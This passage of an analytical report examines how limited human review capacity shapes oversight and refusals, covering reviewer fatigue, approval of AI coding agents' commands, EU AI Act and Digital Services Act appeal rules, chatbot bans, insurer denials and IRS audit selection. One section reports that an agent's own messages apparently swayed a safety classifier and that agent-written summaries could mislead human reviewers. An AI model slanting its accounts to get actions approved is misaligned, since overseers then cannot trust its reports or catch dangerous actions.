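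### Long sessions in breast screening and airport security

Breast screening offers a much larger test of fatigue, with real patients. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts in England read X-ray images from more than a million women. The study compared cases by how many the expert had already read since a break of at least 20 minutes.

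| | Start of session | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

Although the experts sped up over the session, the share of cancers they found did not fall measurably. They called back fewer healthy women, so their overall accuracy improved. Multiplied out over 200 cases, the confidence interval still allows for the odds of finding a cancer to be about a fifth lower at the end, but even that decline would be far milder than the collapse in Turan's model.

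A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss did find a small decline over the first 100 cases of a session. In its data on 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The radiologists may have become more reluctant to call women back, as people do when targets are rare.

The findings from airport security also depend on working conditions. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they liked found as many simulated threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes. Performance declined only when the bags came quickly.

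The experts who read X-rays in England worked under different conditions from people who click through permission prompts. They had to read at least 5,000 women's images a year to qualify. They chose their own pace and breaks, and they knew that a miss could be fatal. A trained investigator reading threats of violence might work under similar conditions if the company gave her enough time. A developer who keeps getting interrupted while trying to finish a program does not, and neither does a reviewer whose employer responds to a backlog by cutting the minutes per case.

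### Deferring to an expert who tires

If reviewers' fatigue is predictable, software can adjust for it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for both how hard a case looks and how many cases the expert has already handled. Most earlier learning-to-defer methods assume that the expert is as good at the end of the day as at the beginning.

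In FALCON's training simulation, the expert's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Only the cases she handles add to her workload. The system learns by trial and error to maximize correct answers while keeping the expert's share of the cases within set limits. It has an incentive to leave easy cases to the AI early on, because giving them to the expert would make her less accurate when a hard one arrives.

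Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four image collections, including slides of colon tissue, and FALCON came first on all four. The table gives scores for one collection, with three types of simulated expert. Each score is roughly the average accuracy, in per cent, as the AI's share of the cases goes from none to all.

| How the expert's accuracy changes | FALCON | Best of the others |
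|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Falls gradually after a peak | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 71.7 | 67.5 |

In this simulation, the advantage was larger when the expert got tired. Dividing the cases between the expert and the AI also worked better than giving them all to either one, but only when she got tired.

All the experts were simulated, as in Turan's work. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with a decline taken from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still came first. The much larger study of breast screening found no such fall, so a hospital that relied on the 1997 curve might take cases away from experts who were still reading well. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring, which would be a poor assumption for a reviewer who has just read a detailed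 plan to kill someone.

### More staff, shorter shifts and better summaries

A critic could reply that companies should respond to reviewer fatigue by improving working conditions, and that escalating less is the cheaper option. The case for more staff is strong even in Turan's model. If two reviewers with C = 25 shared all 125 actions, and the dangerous ones were spread evenly, about 23% of the dangerous actions would get through, compared with 42% for one reviewer using the best threshold. With five reviewers, nobody would have to do more than 25 reviews, and no dangerous actions would get through.

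Fatigue is therefore a reason to escalate less only while the number of reviewers is fixed. It is fixed on any given day, and to solve the problem permanently, the imaginary service would need to go from 20 reviewers to about 280. Hiring more reviewers also does little for coding agents, because the reviewer is usually the user.

Adding reviewers would not solve the problem either if each of them misses most of what matters. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and reviewers make independent mistakes, two would catch 31% and five would catch 61%. Their mistakes are probably not independent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to help people find rare targets, including letting two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of common targets with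 feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Breast screening in England already uses two readers per woman, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into the work did not detect more cancers than double reading.

The evidence for compulsory short shifts is mixed. Anthropic's figures suggest that starting afresh could raise the testers' detection rate from 5% to 17%, a useful gain that would still leave most of the dangerous commands undetected. In breast screening, experts called back more healthy women after a break, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting the experts choose the length of their sessions. Slowing the flow of cases may help more than shortening the shift, because airport screeners' performance declined only when the bags came quickly.

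Giving reviewers better information about each case looks more promising, though most of the evidence comes from software reviewers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests Caper, a system that decides whether to approve a coding agent's commands. Some of the tests pair identical-looking commands, one of which runs a harmful tool and the other a harmless one. Approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocking, while observing the actual effects reduced both. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. A person who sees only the command's text would have the same difficulty as the text-based approvers, even when well rested.

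It also matters who writes the summary. Anthropic's classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's instructions when it could read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. The company thinks the agent's account of what it was doing may have influenced the classifier's decisions. A summary that the agent writes for a human reviewer could mislead the reviewer in the same way.

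These remedies can be combined with fewer escalations. For permission prompts, the measurements support letting a classifier handle routine commands and asking people only about the few that could do serious damage. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. There is much less evidence that reading more cases worsens the decisions of experts who work at their own pace on cases that need judgement, and cutting escalations to them might simply let through cases they would have caught.

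### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in a way that suits the risk and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

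Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the duties will probably not cover most of the reviews described so far, because an ordinary chatbot or coding agent is not usually a high-risk system.

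Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company could send fewer decisions to people and still comply, as long as the oversight is effective.

A reviewer who approves everything because she has only seconds for each case would probably not meet that standard. She may have the authority to override the system, but she can't really use it without time to read the case. Time is arguably part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. A company could answer that the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum reading time, and that Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own resources. It could also point to the reviewer's training on automation bias.

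A regulator would then need evidence of how the reviews work in practice. Reading times and the share of decisions overturned would be a start, but a low share could mean either that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking. Planting known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, would help distinguish the two.

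## How many legitimate people are refused because appeals and staff are scarce?

An appeal is usually the only way to undo a wrongful refusal, but someone has to read it. When companies publish their reversals, the figures include only mistakes they have acknowledged, leaving out people who never appealed and people whose appeals failed because nobody looked closely. For chatbots, the number of wrongful refusals is unknown, and estimates from the published figures can differ by a factor of 50.

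### Anthropic's bans and appeals

The figures below come from Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals / bans | Overturn rate | Reversals / bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
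| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold in the last period, but reversals rose about 25-fold. At the previous overturn rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, so the rise in appeals doesn't explain the other 29,000 or so. One faulty rule may have banned a large group of innocent users whom Anthropic later restored together. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. The two 2025 updates describe bans for breaking the Usage Policy, and the 2026 updates also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Users can probably prove where they live more easily than they can prove that a conversation was innocent, so more bans based on location could have raised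 the overturn rate.

The overturn rate in the table is reversals divided by appeals received, including any undecided ones. If half of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, about 21% of decided appeals were reversed. Some backlog is likely, since Anthropic warns banned users that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and "an increase in email volume".

If each appeal takes ten minutes and each reviewer handles 36 a day, handling the appeals from the second half of 2025 would have needed about eight reviewers working every day of the week. Handling those from the first half of 2026 would have needed 61. Eight reviewers would have had about 77 seconds for each appeal in the first half of 2026.

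Anthropic tells users that its Safeguards team can investigate why their account was disabled, but none of its figures show how many appeals a person read. OpenAI says in its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act that it "generally" lets users appeal when it terminates their accounts, and that a human agent reviews the appeal.

OpenAI gives no totals for bans or appeals on its transparency page, but it does count requests for personal data. According to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI received about 1.63 million requests from people for copies of their data in 2024, denied 534, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Software can probably handle most of those requests, whereas an appeal often needs judgement, but OpenAI could presumably count its appeals too.

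### From reversals to an error rate

The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of the bans in the first half of 2026. This is a floor on the errors that Anthropic acknowledged, give or take appeals that carried over from one half-year to the next. To estimate all the wrongful bans, one also needs the error rate among people who did not appeal. Let B be the number of bans, A the number of appeals, R the number of reversals and u the share of unappealed bans that were wrong. If every decision on appeal was correct, then

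wrongful bans = R + u × (B − A).

Anthropic has published B, A and R, but u is unknown.

| Share of unappealed bans that were wrong | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 150,000 | 1.3% |
| 10.6%, as among appeals | about 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 20% | about 2.2 million | 20% |

The 1.2 million figure comes from applying the overturn rate to everybody, but people who appeal are not a random sample. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than fraudsters with spare accounts, which would make u lower than 10.6%. Many banned accounts may also be automated, and one person who runs a thousand of them counts as a thousand bans. If 10 million of the bans hit automated accounts whose owners never appealed, that would leave 1.4 million bans of real people. If 10.6% of those were wrong, there would be about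 148,000 wrongful bans.

But innocent people also have reasons not to appeal, and those who don't would raise u. They may not understand the notice, may expect no answer, or may find it easier to switch to another chatbot. Anthropic's appeal form works only for someone who can log in to the banned account, so a person who has lost access to her email might never reach it.

The appeal decisions may also be wrong. A reviewer with 77 seconds might uphold a ban that she would have reversed after ten minutes, and the statistics would then count it as correct. A shortage of staff can therefore lower the overturn rate while it increases the number of innocent people who stay banned. (Rechecking a random sample of bans would give a much better estimate.)

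### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on how online services handle content. Under Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, an online platform must give users at least six months to complain, electronically and for free, about removed content or suspended accounts. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" and give reasons for its decision. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. The Act doesn't define "timely", and supervising decisions may take much less time than reading every complaint.

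How far this protects chatbot users is unclear. Article 20 applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, but most chatbot conversations are private. The article covers decisions a platform makes because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, so a ban for living in an unsupported country may fall outside it. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to fall under the Act. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20.

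In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI then had four months to meet extra duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to minors and to users' wellbeing. The designation does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it does not by itself give a banned user the rights in Article 20.

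The standard data tables that both companies publish under the Act are the place to find complaint counts and decision times. They cover only the EU, so readers can't combine them with Anthropic's global totals. The times can also mislead, because OpenAI calculates the median for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, ignoring how many reports each subcategory received. Suppose three subcategories have medians of 1, 2 and 200 hours, and received 10, 10 and 10,000 reports. The table would show two hours, although about half of all reports took 200 hours or more.

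Most of the evidence on how Article 20 works comes from social media and shopping platforms. They have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds reversals in 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. A shop may remove a product until the seller sends a missing document and then restore it, which counts as a reversal even if the removal was justified, so SHEIN's first decisions were probably not ten times as bad as YouTube's.

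Raw counts of appeals can also mislead. In one set of figures for the blogging site Tumblr, from Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, 144 of 153 appeals (94%) from people who had reported content were not about a decision on an earlier report.

The Act also lets platforms save staff time by suspending the handling of complaints from users who repeatedly submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, about 1.52 million of them by YouTube. These may have stopped a lot of spam and left more time for serious complaints. But if the platform wrongly judged a user's earlier complaints unfounded, that user also loses the means of correcting its next mistake.

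Some people never find out that they can complain. The Act requires a platform to tell anyone who reports content what it decided and how to contest the decision. The accountancy firm KPMG compared audits of large platforms for 2024/2025 and found that auditors gave negative opinions on this duty more often than on any other, in 43% of the reports. OpenAI may have the same problem. In the CCDH test, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin submitted 20 reports through the reporting route for EU users and received one response.

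### Appeals to an outside body

Article 21 lets a user take a dispute with a platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's charges, according to Prighter's copy of the text. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* by the Czech regulator CTU. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

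Few people get this far. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. The platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 that reached a decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that they may have lost many of these by default, rather than because their own appeal staff were wrong. The Centre, a certified body that covers six social media platforms and no chatbots, issued about 10,300 decisions in a year, 88% of them against the platform. In 72% of cases, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not provided the content in question. When it could read the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

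Suspended users benefited least from the process. They sent Appeals Centre Europe over 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. Because platforms rarely supplied the content that led to the suspension, the Centre decided fewer than 150 cases on their merits and overturned the suspension in 35% of those. The remaining eligible cases could get at most a default decision, which the platform was free to ignore. Across all types of dispute, the Centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

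A successful appeal may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled content as User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. In 35.8% of the body's completed cases, the platform corrected its decision soon after receiving the user's explanation, before User Rights had ruled. Many of these users might have won earlier if someone at the platform had read their explanation the first time.

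### Vetted access for researchers

Some legitimate users know in advance that safety checks will keep stopping them, such as security researchers who have to write about attacks and biologists who have to ask about the dangerous viruses they study. Vetted access lets these people apply for a less restricted service, so the company examines each applicant once instead of dealing with the same false alarm repeatedly.

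OpenAI launched a scheme of this kind for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed the most permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes special access for selected customers in biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI considers what the customer intends to do and how good its biosafety and security controls are. Approved customers get detailed answers on sensitive biology, but the model still refuses to help make weapons.

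Review time presumably depends on the route. Software can do most of an identity check in minutes. Judging a laboratory's controls requires someone who understands laboratories, and a company has few such people. If a full assessment takes two hours, one assessor working six hours a day can complete three, so 1,000 applications would take her about 333 working days.

The two-hour assessment can still save time overall, since reading 12 flags at ten minutes each takes just as long. Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. At that rate, a researcher who asks 20 a day would trigger 12 false flags in about nine working days. Vetting her would therefore save time within two weeks if reviewers would otherwise read every flag. If nobody would read them, vetting would take up the company's time without saving any, but it would still let her get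 on with her work.

Legitimate people are most likely to be refused when they cannot easily prove that they are legitimate. A large security firm has an account representative and a compliance department. An independent researcher or a student may have neither, and an applicant without accepted identity documents may not get past the first step. Strict criteria are easy to defend for biology, where one wrong approval could contribute to a catastrophe, but harder to defend when the company judges applicants by their employer because it has no time to assess them properly.

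### Health insurance

American health insurers have refused people's requests on a large scale for years, and many must by law report what happens on appeal. The best figures cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it.

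*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF used data that insurers report to the regulator and left out withdrawn and dismissed requests, according to *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*, from Becker's.

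| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 4.1 million × 11.5% | about 470,000 |
| Denials fully or partly reversed | 470,000 × 80.7% | about 380,000 |
| Reversals as a share of denials | 380,000 / 4.1 million | about 9% |
| Denials never appealed | 4.1 million − 470,000 | about 3.6 million |

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their denials, compared with 0.37% of bans at Anthropic. If one in ten of the denials that nobody appealed was wrong, that would add 360,000 wrongful refusals, nearly as many as the insurers reversed. An overturned denial may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had at the time, because doctors sometimes send better records with the appeal. But the patient was entitled to the treatment all along, and a phone call asking for the records might have avoided the refusal. People are appealing somewhat more often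 than in 2019, when the share was 7.5%, according to KFF.

The newest figures, for 2025, come from a different source, the statistics that insurers must now post on their websites. KFF examined 14 insurers with about 71 million members in three kinds of plan, according to MedCity News' *KFF* (2026). The reversal rates below come from *Where prior authorization stands*, also from Becker's.

| Type of plan, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
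|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Plans on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 12% denial rate for Medicare Advantage in 2025 can't be compared directly with the previous year's 7.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* also notes that insurers combine all medical items and services in their totals, so it is impossible to see which ones they refused.

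Comparing insurers helps to separate denials caused by a shortage of reviewers from those caused by policy. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance Health 4.2%, according to ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026). If a shortage of reviewers caused denials, we would expect the insurer with more requests to review to deny a larger share. But Elevance, which denied the smaller share, received 3.0 requests per member, while UnitedHealth received 1.0. Multiplying these figures gives almost the same number of denials per 100 members, 12.6 at Elevance and 12.8 at UnitedHealth. The two companies apparently differ in which treatments need permission, and UnitedHealth may require it for the ones it is more likely to refuse. Hiring more reviewers would not change such a policy.

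### Cigna's bulk denials and the nH Predict lawsuit

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis. It passed mismatches to the company's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

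The 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes a claim, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 200 doctors working six hours a day for two months. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process. It said that the system sped up payment for routine claims, and that no patient went without care because the system applied only after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

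Less is established about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients accuse UnitedHealth of using the program's predictions to override doctors and cut care short. They allege an error rate of about 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

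Even if both figures are right, the first is an overturn rate, which covers only denials that were appealed. Using it as the error rate for all denials is the same mistake as applying Anthropic's 10.6% to every ban. With so few appeals, the estimate could be far too high or far too low. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. He ruled on which claims the court could hear, not on whether the allegations were true.

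A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is consistent with the families' account, but it does not show that nH Predict caused the increase.

### Customer-service bots

People who want to contest a refusal often reach another piece of software first. The contact point for EU users in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is an AI chat interface. OpenAI also lists an American freephone number, which may not work or be free from Europe. Anthropic also directs its EU users to a chat tool. A bot can answer common questions immediately and leave staff more time for difficult cases, but it can also keep difficult cases from reaching them. This nearly happened to Allan Brooks, who got automated messages before a human reply that missed the point.

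In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. These figures don't show how many customers wanted to speak to a person and gave up. Repeat enquiries could have fallen because the bot solved customers' problems or because customers stopped trying.

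In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Its customers had lost access to staff because of a spending decision that the company was able to reverse.

Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to let users choose how to contact them, and the means of contact may not "solely rely on automated tools". Unlike Article 20, it covers online services generally, not just platforms, so it is more likely to help an ordinary chatbot user. It sets no deadline for a person to answer, so a service could formally comply while keeping users waiting for weeks.

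### Scarcity, cost-saving or policy

A refusal results from scarcity if one more reviewer, applying the same rules, would have prevented or corrected it. Anthropic's slow replies to banned users meet this test because the company attributes them to the volume of email. Whether scarcity caused the bans themselves is much less clear. A faulty detection rule would have banned the same people with any number of reviewers, although more reviewers might have restored their accounts sooner.

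A shortage of reviewers is also a weaker excuse after a year than after a month. No company can recruit and train 53 reviewers in the week that appeals increase eightfold. But spending ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or $3.3 million at an invented cost of $50 an hour. A large AI company could afford that, so if its appeals still go unread a year later, it has chosen to spend the money on something else.

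A company might reasonably reply that most appeals come from spammers, and that the same $3.3 million would prevent more harm if it paid staff to read flags about planned violence. This could well be true, and it would justify giving each appeal a quick first look and reading only the plausible ones closely, but not rejecting the rest without telling people that nobody had read their appeal.

Scarcity also cannot explain why an unread case ends in refusal. If Cigna's doctors had no time to read 300,000 claims, the company could have paid them unread. Denying them instead saved Cigna money and shifted the cost to patients and their doctors, few of whom were likely to appeal. A chatbot company has less financial reason to ban innocent customers, since it loses their subscriptions. But it loses little by banning a free user, and it may face serious blame for leaving a dangerous account open.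 In both industries, a wrong refusal mainly harms the person refused, so the company has little reason to find out how often it was wrong.

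## Which kinds of cases are systematically passed over?

If the imaginary service chose its 720 cases by lottery, it would miss about the same share of flags of every kind. A priority rule should miss fewer real cases overall, but it tends to miss the same kinds every day. Starvation causes this repeated neglect even when the ranking is right. Four other mechanisms can make the ranking wrong or base it on the wrong thing.

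### Four mechanisms

Scores may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Research on selective classification, in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people, found this problem early. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the method on five image and text datasets. Leaving out uncertain cases raised average accuracy on all five but often widened the gaps between groups. In one language task, when a model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on its second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on its worst.

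One of the tests used chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including those nobody has treated yet. If only uncertain cases go to a doctor, she won't see these patients. Jones and colleagues narrowed such gaps by training models to be about equally accurate on every group, but this required knowing which group each training example belonged to.

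Preferring cases that are quick to close is partly sensible, since the review cut-off is based on value per minute. It becomes a mistake when a company counts closed cases instead of prevented harm. Suppose a reviewer can spend her six hours on 36 short cases, of which one in 100 is real, or on one long investigation with an even chance of being real. The long investigation finds more real cases on average, 0.5 against 0.36, but it counts as one closed case instead of 36.

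Some harm builds up over many conversations and scores low in each. Suppose one user in 10,000 is sinking into a dangerous delusion, and a certain kind of conversation is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. One such conversation raises the probability to 0.02%, far too low for anyone to read it. Ten multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9%, and fourteen raise it to about 62%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats every conversation as independent evidence, and a novelist may also return to the same subject every evening. Software that scores each conversation separately never combines this evidence. Scoring whole accounts would help, but a month of conversations takes much longer to read than a single conversation, and the company has to look at more of the user's private messages.

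Lykouris and Weng's priority line guards against selective feedback, which arises because a company learns the outcome only for cases it reviews. Suppose 5% of flags about weapons and 8% of flags about stalking are real, but the software estimates 5% and 1%. If people review only flags with an estimate of at least 3%, nobody will review the stalking flags, and the company won't learn that 1% is too low. If the company then trains new software on its records and counts unreviewed flags as harmless, the estimate for stalking will fall towards zero.

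### Tax audits by mail

The best-documented preference for quick cases is at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax authority. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a spike in audits among people with the lowest incomes, which it links to audits that the IRS conducts mainly by mail before paying a refund. Random audits showed that people with higher incomes were more likely to understate their tax and the average correction was largest in the top tenth of incomes.

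*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first released as a working paper in January 2023) looked at differences by race. It used anonymised data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which avoid selective feedback because they include people the IRS would not normally have chosen.

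Neither the IRS nor the researchers knew the taxpayers' race. The researchers estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. If these three clues are independent among people of the same race, then b is proportional to

P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black) × P(Black).

The same product for non-Black people gives the probability that the taxpayer is not Black, and the two must add up to 1.

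They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first weights each return by b to calculate the audit rate for Black taxpayers, and by 1 − b to calculate the rate for everyone else. This estimate is too low if, among people with the same b, Black taxpayers are audited more often than others. The second fits a straight line to audits against b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. This estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often. Voter records from North Carolina, which gave the race of many taxpayers, supported both conditions, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

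The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the average audit rate was about 0.5%. Results were similar in other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. Software chose most of these returns without using race. According to government documents, the main program was meant to find people who were not entitled to credits, for example because a child they claimed did not live with them. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different objectives while keeping the number of audits the same.

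| How the rule chooses returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS could not follow the rules based on actual amounts, because it learns those amounts only by auditing. Elzayn and colleagues use these rules to show that changing the objective would reverse the gap even with perfect information. The largest sums of unreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. The researchers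 suggest that this is partly because the rules for the credit stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child.

An EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 to audit, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Switching to total underreporting as the basis for selecting audits would raise the share of audited returns that have substantial business income from 3% to 93% and increase the total cost nearly tenfold.

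The IRS could use these figures to defend its mail audits. Audits chosen by the rule that predicts overclaimed credits find an average of $5,952 per return, and those chosen by the rule that predicts total underreporting find $10,164. The credit audits cost about $33 each on average and the others about $345, so they find roughly $180 and $30 per dollar spent. With a fixed budget, the cheaper audits would seem to find more. The real difference is probably smaller, because an agency that could afford only a tenth as many audits would pick the most extreme returns. If the IRS could get a larger budget, the expensive audits would still bring in far more than they cost.

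Cost doesn't fully explain the high audit rate for EITC claimants, which goes back to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration that preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. The choice of objective also matters separately from cost. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the share of business returns constant, targeting total underreporting still selected a smaller share of Black claimants than the IRS did.

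Mail audits can also look more accurate than they are. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out in 2024 that the IRS counts these cases as audits that led to a change, and uses past results to plan future audits. The IRS could therefore keep choosing the kinds of people who don't reply, whether or not they owe anything. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Someone may not reply because they have moved, so a case that closes quickly can make the records misleading.

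### What the IRS changed

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings and promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that the IRS's main division for individual taxpayers then started 53% fewer EITC audits, down from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024. The division moved staff to other audits, so its total number of audits hardly changed.

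The IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a changing stream of returns, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). Many EITC claimants file early in the season, and those who file late look very different. With fixed numbers, the IRS had picked too many returns from some streams when it could have audited more complex returns from people with higher incomes.

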